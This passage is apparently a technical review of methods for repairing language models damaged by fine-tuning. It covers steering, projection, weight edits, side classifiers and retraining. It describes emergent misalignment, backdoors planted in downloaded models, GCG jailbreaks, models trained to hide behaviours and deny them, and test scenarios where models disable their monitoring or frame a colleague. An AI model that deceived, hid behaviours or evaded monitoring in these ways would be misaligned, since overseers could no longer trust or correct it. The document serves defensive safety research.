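A vector taken from one damaged model can sometimes repair another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) builds on experiments by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who studied emergent misalignment in versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to the undamaged chat model at a single middle layer made up to half its answers misaligned.

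Projecting such directions out had the opposite effect. In a model trained on bad medical advice with a few very small adapters, removing each layer's own direction reduced the misalignment rate from 11.25% to 0%, and removing one direction from all the layers reduced it to 1%. Removing the same medical direction from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, with many more and larger adapters, reduced the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. A repairer without examples of the fault could therefore borrow a direction from a surrogate model, much as RESTA borrows a harm vector. The two models would still need a common origin, which these had.

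Nadaf took the directions from the aligned model, before any damage. The model read each answer twice, each time after a different system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other as carefully cautious. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf did this in four subject areas and kept four directions from each. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which fits the hypothesis that a model represents bad characters in much the same way whatever the subject.

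A set of directions like this is called a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U hold the directions, projecting out the whole subspace means computing

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Nadaf first projected out the subspace at every step of a harmful fine-tune. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the projection and 27.5% when Nadaf projected out a random subspace of the same size. Adding the subspace's directions to the undamaged model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The model trained with the projection also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the projection may have stopped it from playing any bad character. Nadaf didn't test this explanation or the model's general abilities.

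Projecting out the subspace was much less effective on a model that had already been damaged, which is the case that matters for repair. Nadaf found that misalignment fell by only 36% (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while projecting out a random subspace made no difference. The subspace seems to be necessary for this kind of misalignment to form, but most of the misbehaviour can continue without it afterwards. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining misalignment affected the answers by other routes or whether the projection was weaker when applied so late.

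Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from the same model family, so the source of the directions may matter. Their directions came from a damaged model's own good and bad answers, while Nadaf's came from giving a healthy model descriptions of a reckless speaker. The two experiments also used different questions, judges and layers, and nobody has compared the two sources directly. Still, a repairer who can collect bad answers from the damaged model should probably use them instead of a description.

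Nadaf also tried three weight edits to make the repair permanent, but none removed the misalignment. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made, but that component accounted for only 0.3% of those changes. Another removed the directions from the weights that write to the activations. When Nadaf extracted the pattern again, about 97% of it reappeared within the removed directions, and bringing the misalignment back took no more steering than before. All three edits translated the directions into weights in the same simple way, and a different translation might work.

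Steering away from a bad character during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate from 24% to 51%. The experiment had only one run per condition, but the result fits Anthropic's explanation of why steering toward the bad trait helps. If the steering opposes the training data, training changes the weights further to compensate, and those changes remain when the steering stops.

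### Steering only the tokens that need it

Shifting every token's activations in the same direction can make a model unusable. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* tested activation addition, which adds the refusal direction to a model's activations, on five fine-tuned models. The share of harmless instructions that the models refused rose by 94 percentage points on average.

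In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) therefore steer only the tokens that look misaligned. They wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake and a user asks about it, and told the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations to get an honesty direction and a boundary m between honest and dishonest scores.

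They compared two selective methods with ordinary uniform steering. With d pointing toward dishonesty, to match the formulas above, and ρ standing for the score h·d, the first method moves a misaligned token to a target score s that is typical of honest answers:

h′ = h − (ρ − s)d if ρ > m.

The other reflects the token across the boundary:

h′ = h − 2α(ρ − m)d if ρ > m.

The target and mirror methods both leave every other token unchanged. In the toy model, the boundary might be 3.9, halfway between the two averages. The bad token with a score of 7 would move to 1.4 under the target method and to 0.8 under the mirror method with α = 1. The good token with a score of 1.4 would stay at 1.4.

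Herbster and colleagues first tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to deceive. All three methods restored much of the models' honesty. Uniform steering reduced general ability on every benchmark and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. The target method did well except when it was used to make Llama more honest. Many of Llama's activations on neutral prompts lay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method made large, unnecessary corrections to them. The mirror method, which corrects tokens less the closer they are to the boundary, did the least damage.

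The researchers then took the honesty direction from the aligned Llama model and applied it to a copy that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The target method raised the score to 79.4% and the mirror method to 74.6%, both well above the original. But about half of the model's misalignment on open-ended questions remained, with the rate falling from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target method and to 20.8% with the mirror method.

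Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, so a direction taken from a trusted model should stay useful on later, untrusted versions. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that enough of the direction survived for steering to work. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that emergent misalignment broadly shifts a model's representation of truth, and that misaligned models defend false claims much more often than aligned ones. A repairer should therefore check an old direction on the damaged model before relying on it.

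Honesty steering can also help a repairer identify the fault. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases when it could steer these models with Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction, and in about 40% when it had an earlier honesty-steering tool.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) also steer selectively, but they define normal behaviour instead of a fault. They had three models play hundreds of characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each model, they took its average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average across the characters. A model's position along the resulting direction shows how far it is from its usual assistant character. Their method, activation capping, changes activations only when they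 fall outside a normal range along this direction, moving them back to the edge of that range.

In one test conversation, Llama-3.3-70B drifted away from its usual character while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this. Across the tests, it reduced harmful or bizarre answers without reducing the models' abilities. However, the tests used healthy models that drifted during a conversation, not models that fine-tuning had damaged. If training has changed a model's usual character, a normal range measured on that model would include the fault, so the repairer would have to measure the range on a reference model instead.

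### HyperSafe

Some repairs read the activations without changing them. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that uses a fine-tuned model's activations to estimate whether a prompt is harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers exactly as it would have without the repair, which avoids the loss of quality that steering can cause.

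Training a separate side network for every damaged model would take data and time. HyperSafe uses another network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the side network's weights:

1. Fine-tune copies of an aligned model on 18 harmless datasets, and train a side network for each copy.
2. For each copy, average the activations at every layer over 50 prompts from its own task. Aliev and colleagues call this the model's fingerprint.
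3. Train the hypernetwork to predict a side network's weights from a fingerprint.
4. To repair a new model, take its fingerprint and run the hypernetwork once.

Aliev and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on 12 datasets, leaving out the datasets under test each time they trained the hypernetwork. Before the repair, the models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of harmful prompts on average, depending on the model family and the set of prompts. Afterwards, no model exceeded 0.7% on any set. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. A few losses were larger, such as a drop from 94.1% to 90.6% for a Llama model that sorts news stories.

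The fingerprint requires prompts from the model's own task, which someone who doesn't know the training data may have to guess. This may not matter much, since without task-specific prompts, accuracy on harder tasks fell by two or three points and safety held up. Somebody must also first build the hypernetwork for the right model family, which is a bigger obstacle.

HyperSafe also assumes that harmful answers follow harmful prompts. This is reasonable for a model that has stopped refusing, but not for one with emergent misalignment, which might suggest robbing a bank when a user asks for quick ways to make money. That prompt is harmless, so a network trained to recognise harmful prompts is unlikely to block the answer. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger looks harmless.

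### SPECTRA

A repairer who wants to pass on a repaired model needs the repair in its weights. SPECTRA, the method that *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes, takes the direction r that governs refusal in the aligned model and writes it into one layer of the damaged one. It first runs harmful prompts through the damaged model and finds the main directions in the layer's outputs, which form the columns of a matrix U. It then changes the layer's weights W to

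W′ = W + α r rᵀUUᵀW.

If the layer used to produce the output h, it now produces

h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀUUᵀh.

The new weights therefore steer the model toward refusal by an amount β that depends on the prompt. β should be large for a harmful prompt, because much of h should lie along the directions in U, and close to zero for a harmless one. This works without a separate classifier or steering code.

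The formula also shows that SPECTRA amplifies a refusal signal that is already there. If fine-tuning had erased the signal from h, β would be zero and the edit would do nothing. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical text, the layer's contribution along the refusal direction had fallen by only about a quarter, leaving most of it to amplify.

The experiments used five published models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. SPECTRA worked best on a Gemma-2 finance model, where the attack success rate fell from 21% to 0% on ordinary harmful requests, from 72% to 7% on harmful requests about finance, and from 66% to 1% against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply. It helped less on the Llama-2 finance model, where GCG's success rate fell from 62% to 47%. The four models other than the Gemma-2 finance model almost never complied with ordinary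 harmful requests even before SPECTRA was applied, so the experiment mostly tested their resistance to attacks.

False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, a large improvement over activation addition. The method needs some tuning, because each model required its own value of α and number of directions in U.

The edit also requires the aligned model. In a simpler version without U, the aligned model's refusal direction cut GCG's success rate against the medical Llama from 31% to 4%, while the damaged model's own direction cut it only to 25%. For misalignment, directions from a damaged model seem to have worked better. This may be because refusal is easier to identify in a healthy model, while what went wrong is easier to identify in a damaged one.

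### When the fault isn't one known, always-active direction

Steering along a single direction works best when that direction accounts for the whole fault, the repairer can find it, and it is active whenever they examine the model. With real damage, any one of these conditions may not hold.

There is fairly strong evidence that a single direction rarely accounts for all of a model's misalignment. Projecting out Nadaf's whole subspace removed only about a third of the misalignment in a damaged model, and Wang and colleagues found that turning up the toxic persona feature reproduced some kinds of misbehaviour but not others. Soligo and colleagues trained the smallest possible adapter that would still cause emergent misalignment, which amounts to adding a single vector to the activations. That vector was almost unrelated to their shared misalignment direction (a cosine similarity of 0.04), yet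 either could misalign the model. They found signs that the two have similar effects in later layers, so different directions can cause the same fault, and removing one may leave others in place.

A direction may also change with the character a model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extracted directions for the same traits while models played different characters. A trait such as assertiveness had a different direction under each character, and the differences affected how well steering worked. Vectors taken from a model's usual assistant character may therefore work less well when it plays another. This is a particular concern if the damage consists of a new character. It may also partly explain why Nadaf's directions, which came from a healthy assistant, did so little after the damage.

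A repairer who can't describe the fault can sometimes discover its subject from the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Their activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the training data, and the differences were enough to identify the subject. A repairer who knows the subject can better choose which situations to test and which persona vectors to extract. But the comparison requires the model from before the fine-tuning.

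Backdoors are the hardest case. Without the trigger, the repairer has no bad answers to average, and the activations on ordinary prompts may contain nothing to remove. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. The work is meant for people who download an "abliterated" model, whose refusal direction somebody has removed, and can't tell whether that person also planted a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names.

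Someone who doesn't know a model's training history wouldn't know the trigger for its backdoor, so Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect models with hidden behaviour. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but anyone who knew the trigger would already have solved most of the problem.

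Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Some of the more encouraging results therefore warrant caution. Anthropic's finding that steering during training does little or no harm to a model's abilities is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and several of the tests that SPECTRA passed are also multiple-choice.

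Knowing what the backdoor does helps a little in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that made a model perform the planted action without the trigger. They compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger meant, for instance that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a new benchmark and found that some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

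A repairer who has a reference model can try to catch the trigger when it arrives. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the earlier weights from the fine-tuned ones and breaks the difference down into its strongest components,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ gives a component's strength, and u and v are directions. The strongest components correspond to behaviours that the model has newly acquired. The method then monitors the running model for activations that line up unusually well with these directions. On models with a backdoor that bypasses refusals, it stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. It needed neither the trigger nor the training data, but it would not find a backdoor that was already in the earlier model.

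## Retraining on a small set of good examples

The repairer trains the damaged model briefly on examples of good answers, which changes whichever weights make those answers more likely. Unlike steering, this doesn't require the repairer to first find the pattern in the model's activations that accompanies the fault. It also requires no reference model, no examples of the fault and no knowledge of how the damage happened. But the repairer has little control over what the model learns from the examples, which might be better values or just a new style of answering.

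### The procedure, and why some examples teach more than others

A typical repair goes as follows:

1. Collect questions and pair each with a good answer, written by people or by a sound model.
2. Train the damaged model on a few pairs at a time. Each such batch produces one update to the weights, called a step.
3. Every few steps, measure the model's misalignment rate and its performance on its own task.
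4. Stop when the misalignment rate is low enough or the task performance begins to suffer.

In supervised fine-tuning, each step reduces the loss

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y<t),

where x is the question, yₜ is the next token of the good answer, y<t is the part of the answer before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 and pushes the weights much harder. So an example that the damaged model would have answered well anyway changes it very little. The most useful examples should be those on which the model is wrong, but a repairer without records may not know which those are.

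This leaves two practical questions: how many examples a repair needs, and whether it matters what they are about.

### How many examples it takes to restore refusals

Very few examples can restore a model's lost refusals. Guo and colleagues used ten after harmless fine-tuning, and Zhang, He and colleagues used one after harmful fine-tuning. The single example worked within ten passes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also worked whether the damage came from 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. For GPT-4.1, Zhang, He and colleagues used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning interface allows. This cut the attack success rate from 12.4% to 0% in a copy that had lost some of its refusals while learning to write database queries.

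General examples worked best, which helps a repairer who knows nothing about the damage. In a Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, training on one refusal of a general question, such as how to bypass security checks, cut the rate to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal about one specific kind of harm usually cut it less. The rate fell to 0.6% with an example about illegal activity, but only to 15.2% with one about financial advice and 16.4% with one about malware. Adding more examples brought little extra safety and made the models worse at their own tasks.

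Zhang, He and colleagues chose their example with a search that compares the repaired model with the original, undamaged one. Someone who doesn't have the original model can't run that search, but can reuse the published example, which worked on several model families.

Retraining can harm a model that doesn't need it. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the refusals from Google's Gemma 2, but most attempts failed. They then "realigned" these largely undamaged copies, and three of the six training methods made the models less safe. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model should therefore measure how often it refuses harmful requests before retraining it as a precaution.

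The safety data also determines which weaknesses remain. Zhang and colleagues found that damaged models differed considerably in which kinds of harmful requests they would answer, but looked much alike after retraining on the same dataset. Whoever repairs a model should test the kinds of harm that the dataset covers poorly.

### Scoring the model's own answers

Someone who can recognise good answers doesn't have to supply them. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using 30 prompts and a judge model. For a harmful request, the judge grades the harm in the answer and in the reasoning from 1 (none) to 5 (complete help). The model's reward is

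r = 0.75 × (5 − g_answer)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − g_reasoning)/4.

For a harmful request, the model gets a reward of 1 if it refuses after harmless reasoning, and 0.75 if it spells out the harmful plan in its reasoning and then refuses. For a harmless request, the reward rises with the helpfulness of the answer and is 0 for a refusal, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to their weights and scores them all. It then moves the weights in a direction ĝ that favours the changes that scored well:

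θ_new = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ_start).

Here α sets the size of the move. The last term, with strength λ, pulls the weights back toward those of the unsafe starting model. This protects the model's current skills but doesn't restore earlier weights. The method runs the model without calculating gradients, so it needs no more graphics memory than ordinary use.

If a model complies with every harmful request, training has no refusals to reward. Latif and colleagues therefore added a system prompt during training that told the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed it for testing. The repaired model gave unsafe responses less often and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. However, they tried the repair on only one model. They also used the same judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to score responses in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could be specific to what that judge scores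 highly.

### OpenAI's repair of a model trained on insecure code

In one experiment, a small set of examples repaired emergent misalignment, even though no single reply suits every question it affects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. Each repair took 35 steps of four examples, or 140 examples in total, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

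After the 35 steps on secure code, the misalignment rate on 44 questions was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. After the same number of steps on health advice, it was 0.5%. Retraining used about one-fortieth as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment, yet it nearly eliminated the misalignment that these questions detect, even when the examples had nothing to do with code.

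The two repairs differed on other measurements. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Its toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues had found to drive much of the misalignment, became less active but didn't return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in the same field as the original bad examples reverses the damage more effectively, while retraining in another field mainly stops it from spreading to other subjects.

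The 35 steps were also not enough for every kind of misbehaviour. When the researchers used a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind they measured declined during training on secure code, but some took much longer, and a few had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Stopping as soon as the model no longer misbehaves on the standard questions may therefore be too early. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o could still give misaligned answers to prompts resembling its insecure-code training.

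Wang and colleagues used repair data that the undamaged GPT-4o had written, both the secure code and the health advice. Many people repairing a model have no such data. Some of the repair's effect might come from imitating the original model's style. Data from other sources can do harm. After only five to ten steps of training on ordinary text written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and began to give some misaligned answers.

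### Repairs with unrelated data

If health advice can repair a model damaged by code, other unrelated data might work too. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025) used optimistic opinions about AI to repair a Llama model that had been damaged by dangerous medical advice. A more systematic comparison comes from Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They first trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, which, surprisingly, made it broadly misaligned. They then tried four repairs, each with 2,000 examples:

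- correct financial advice
- correct medical advice
- general-knowledge questions from MMLU
- a self-recognition task, in which the model sees two summaries of a news article and has to say which one it wrote.

The self-recognition task paired a summary written by the damaged model with one written by Anthropic's Claude. The model learned to answer only "1" or "2", so this repair gave it no advice and no examples of good conduct.

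Tagade and colleagues measured misalignment as the average of four scores. One was the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another was the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions. The other two came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to disable its monitoring or to frame a colleague. The average was 0.03 for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for the damaged one. All four repairs lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. Self-recognition training left a higher error rate on TruthfulQA (0.25) than the other three (0.12 to 0.15).

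The choice of repair mattered more in two open models, which the researchers had damaged with unpopular tastes, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. In Qwen2.5-32B, the two sets of correct advice returned misalignment to nearly normal after all three kinds of damage, and self-recognition training helped least. Correct advice also worked best in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, though the recovery was less complete. In that model, self-recognition training worked better than the general-knowledge questions after every kind of damage. Correct advice is therefore the better choice when the damage is unknown, because it did well on all three models.

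### Damage as a destabilised character

Tagade and colleagues propose that harmful training makes a model's usual character less stable, and that the bad behaviour comes from this instability rather than from a new, coherent personality. The bad-character hypothesis holds instead that harmful training strengthens a villainous character the model could already play. If the problem is instability, training that steadies the usual character could help whatever its subject, which would explain why training a model to pick out its own summaries makes it less likely to frame a colleague.

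Researchers asked damaged and undamaged models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the damaged models gave many kinds of answer, compared with one or two for the undamaged models, and often failed to name their real developer. Nearly all the damaged models also did no better than chance at recognising their own summaries.

These are correlations, so the researchers also tried to cause the instability directly. They trained models on the self-recognition task with random labels, which should confuse a model about which text is its own. This training increased misalignment in both open models, whether it came before or after the harmful training. They couldn't measure the effect in GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every copy. The result supports their account, though learning random answers could also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to its identity.

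GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code fits this pattern less well. It mostly described itself consistently and correctly, and the instability appeared only when the prompt asked it to reply as a Python string. Training methods that target a model's sense of its own identity also worked less well against this damage than against the damage from training on unpopular tastes.

Research by other groups supports part of the account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measured how models differentiate between characters. Training on insecure code moved this measure outside the range seen in 13 leading models, while matched training on secure code barely changed it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become less active in misaligned models. Turning some of them back up could realign the models, but many of the features that did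 this best had only a limited ability to misalign a healthy model when turned down. Losing parts of the good character may therefore contribute to the damage without being enough to cause it, and a strengthened bad character may also contribute.

Tagade and colleagues also propose, more specifically, that repairs work by restoring abilities that the harmful training had degraded. They tested this by training damaged Qwen models to count the words in a summary. The model trained on unpopular tastes had become much worse at counting, the one trained on risky financial advice had become slightly worse, and the one trained on bad medical advice had become better. As they predicted, practice at counting reduced misalignment in the first two models but not in the third. However, the second model recovered more than its small loss of counting ability would suggest, and the test covered only three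 cases.

Retraining on harmless data does not always repair a model. In the counting experiment, the medical model was as misaligned after 2,000 examples of correct counting as before, although retraining on correct advice had repaired it well.

### Corrections compared with ordinary conversation

None of these comparisons separates the effect of correct content on a repair from the effect of further training of any kind. To separate them, Epifano (2026) gave the same damaged models equal amounts of different training in *Correct, Don't Delete*. The models were copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each with a very small adapter trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat. On average, 28.5% of their coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned.

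Epifano continued training each model for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set paired questions from the harmful training data with corrected answers. The second had correct answers to new medical questions. The third had ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, chosen so that their answers were about as long as the corrected ones. The table gives averages over three training runs.

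| Further training | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.9 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4 |

Training on ordinary conversation halved the misalignment, so much of the apparent effect of good advice may come from further training on any sensible text. Training on the corrections reduced misalignment by a further 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). It also improved the models' answers to medical questions by 14.8 points more than ordinary conversation did, on a 100-point scale, although the repaired models remained about 10 points below the original Qwen.

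The training loss suggests why. At the start of the repair, the damaged models gave the tokens of the correct medical answers a geometric mean probability of about 22%, compared with about 53% for the tokens of the ordinary conversations, so they had more to learn from the medical examples. The two medical sets started with nearly the same loss and had nearly the same effect, which fits Epifano's suggestion that a model learns most during repair where it is wrong.

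The comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of ordinary conversation. UltraChat had also supplied the harmless half of the original training data, so these models had already learned to predict such conversations while giving bad medical advice. A model without that history might gain more from training on them.

### What to do when only the subject is known

The near tie between the two medical sets is good news for someone who doesn't have the harmful training data. Suppose the company with the suspicious chat model notices that its worst answers are about medicine and guesses that somebody trained it on bad medical advice. Instead of recovering the original questions, the company can write new medical questions, have a sound model answer them correctly, and train on the results. In Epifano's experiment, a model trained this way was almost as aligned as one trained on corrected answers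 to the original questions, and its medical answers scored about two points lower in quality.

The answers can come from a model outside the damaged model's family. Epifano used a small Gemini model to write the corrections for Qwen, which suggests that Wang and colleagues' repair would have worked without GPT-4o's own answers.

This experiment differs from the company's situation in some ways. The Gemini model was given three example questions to imitate when it wrote the new ones, whereas the company would have to guess what the original questions were like. The damage consisted of a tiny adapter at one layer of one model. Epifano leaves larger models, full fine-tuning, and whether the repair survives further training for later work.

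The company may also misjudge which subject the harmful training data covered, because emergent misalignment appears in other subjects too. Based on Epifano's loss figures, the company could measure the model's loss on correct answers in several fields and compare it with the loss of a healthy model of similar size. Nobody seems to have tried this for this purpose. A field in which the damaged model does unusually badly would be a good one to correct. If no field stands out, a mixture of correct advice from many fields seems better than ordinary conversation, given the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

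### The response-length confound

Very fast repairs can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. In the initial results, the model's misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. This made length a confound, because it could, in at least two ways, produce the same result as the difference in content. Forty long answers contain more tokens than forty short ones, so the model may have received more training than one would expect from forty examples. The model might also have learned to write long answers, which have more room for explanations and warnings, while remaining just as reckless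 when it answered briefly. Rao and colleagues don't establish which of these happened.

They rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones and reran the experiment. According to their summary, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. Their description of the new runs is less clear-cut. They still mention a trend of realignment soon after the change, and mainly stress that the model could now become misaligned again. The repair probably seemed permanent only because of the difference in length, which probably also explains at least part of its speed. The return of misalignment fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models repaired with good advice can quickly relearn the bad.

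Of the other studies of emergent misalignment described here, only Epifano's matched answer lengths. The corrections were also close in length to the bad answers they replaced, so longer answers probably don't explain the drop from 28.5% to 2.4%. The amount of training can't explain why corrections worked better than ordinary conversation either, since the conversations contained slightly more answer tokens (about 130,000, compared with 116,000). The conversations had much longer prompts, but prompt tokens don't count toward the loss.

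Wang and colleagues compared secure code with health advice, which differ in format as well as subject, so their experiment can't separate the effect of content from that of length. The fall in the toxic persona feature is some evidence that more changed than the length of the answers. But their figure of 35 steps isn't a general estimate of how much training a repair needs.

Tagade and colleagues gave every repair the same number of examples, but the answers in them ranged from a single digit to a passage of advice. Self-recognition and word counting both train a model to reply with a number, yet only self-recognition reduced the misalignment of the medically damaged Qwen model. This suggests that answer length doesn't fully explain why some repairs worked better than others.

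Very short training answers can lower the measured misalignment rate without improving the model's values. The repaired model may start to answer open questions with a bare number or letter, and the judge will usually exclude those replies as incoherent. Reporting the number of excluded answers guards against this. In Epifano's repaired models, at least 1,067 of every 1,120 answers were coherent. The models trained on ordinary conversation gave about twice as many apparent refusals as those trained on corrections, so some of their improvement may have come from declining to answer.

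## Repairs tested on damage they were not designed for

Most repair experiments make the repair easier, because the same researchers damage the model and then repair it, often with the same training method, the same prompt format and closely related data. Somebody who downloads a damaged model without knowing its history can't match the repair to the damage this closely, and should expect at least one mismatch. They may correct medical advice in a model damaged with financial advice, use a different training method from the one that caused the damage, or write their examples in a different prompt format from the harmful ones.

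OpenAI used health advice to repair a model damaged by insecure code, but a single success like this might depend on the particular pairing of damage and repair. Experiments that vary the two independently give more direct evidence about whether repairs work on damage they were not designed for.

### Twelve kinds of damage and twelve kinds of repair

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran such an experiment on emergent misalignment in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026). They combined three subjects (health, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one) to make 12 cells. For each cell, a Gemini model wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one. In one health prompt, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether they can stop taking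 it. The bad answer tells them to go ahead, and the good one sends them to the prescribing doctor. In one finance prompt, the user asks for a summary of a passage that warns against holding too much of an employer's stock, and the bad summary praises the strategy.

The researchers damaged copies of three aligned models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, by training a LoRA adapter for each copy on the bad answers from one cell. They then merged each adapter into the weights and trained a new one on the good answers from one cell. Pairing every kind of damage with every kind of repair gave 144 combinations per model. They tested the repaired models on 240 prompts from 29 subjects.

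Misalignment was low after most repairs, often close to the undamaged model's level. It made little difference in any of the three models whether the good answers shared a subject or task with the bad ones. Askin and colleagues chart every combination but don't discuss the exceptions, so a repairer can't use their results to predict which good data will work badly.

The uniform recovery is surprising because the damage was uneven. In the OLMo model, the average misalignment rate across all 12 cells was 24.2% after training on bad summaries and 62.7% after training on bad tutoring. The average varied little with the subject of the bad answers, from 45.5% to 47.9%. Misbehaviour spread easily to new subjects but less easily to new tasks. Someone testing a suspect model should therefore vary the kind of request as well as its subject.

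The test conditions favored the repairs in some respects. Each repair used as many good examples as there had been bad ones, so the grids don't show whether a small mismatched dataset would work as well. The same Gemini model wrote both the good and the bad examples, and the damage and the repair used identical training settings. The experiment therefore tests mismatches of subject and task, but not of training method or prompt format.

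### Learning from a sound model's outputs

Askin and colleagues also tried repairs in which the original aligned model acted as a teacher and the damaged model as its student. This kind of training is called distillation. They used the 240 broad prompts, with about five answers to each, and compared three ways for the student to learn:

- The student imitates answers that the teacher has written.
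- The student reads the teacher's answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token.
- The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in them guide the training.

All three brought misalignment close to the original model's level, whichever cell had caused the damage.

The second way worked even when the text was harmful. The student learned to match the original model's next-token probabilities on 800 of the examples that had damaged it. Where an example told a patient to stop taking a medicine, the original model would have favoured other words, and the student learned to favour them too. In the Llama model, average misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% with the harmful text, compared with 0.4% with the teacher's answers to the broad prompts. In a Qwen model, it fell from 70.1% to 0.4% with the harmful text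 and 0.6% with the teacher's answers. If a repairer has the original model, the choice of text seems to matter much less than the choice of teacher.

Imitating a misaligned teacher can also make a model worse. Askin and colleagues had misaligned Llama models answer the broad prompts, and used a judge to remove any answers that looked misaligned. Training aligned models to imitate the remaining answers raised their average misalignment rate from 6.7% to 57.6%. Training them on filtered answers to mathematics problems instead raised it to 25.6%. Researchers call this subliminal learning, because the student picks up a trait that isn't visible in the text.

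The teacher and student in these tests came from the same original model. Researchers first saw the effect in such pairs, though some later work has found it between different models. A repairer who wants a sibling model to write good examples should therefore test the sibling's behaviour first, rather than only reading its answers for anything harmful.

### Six training methods for damage and repair

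For lost refusals, Zhang and colleagues tested mismatches between training methods. They compared four forms of supervised fine-tuning:

- LoRA
- QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a compressed model
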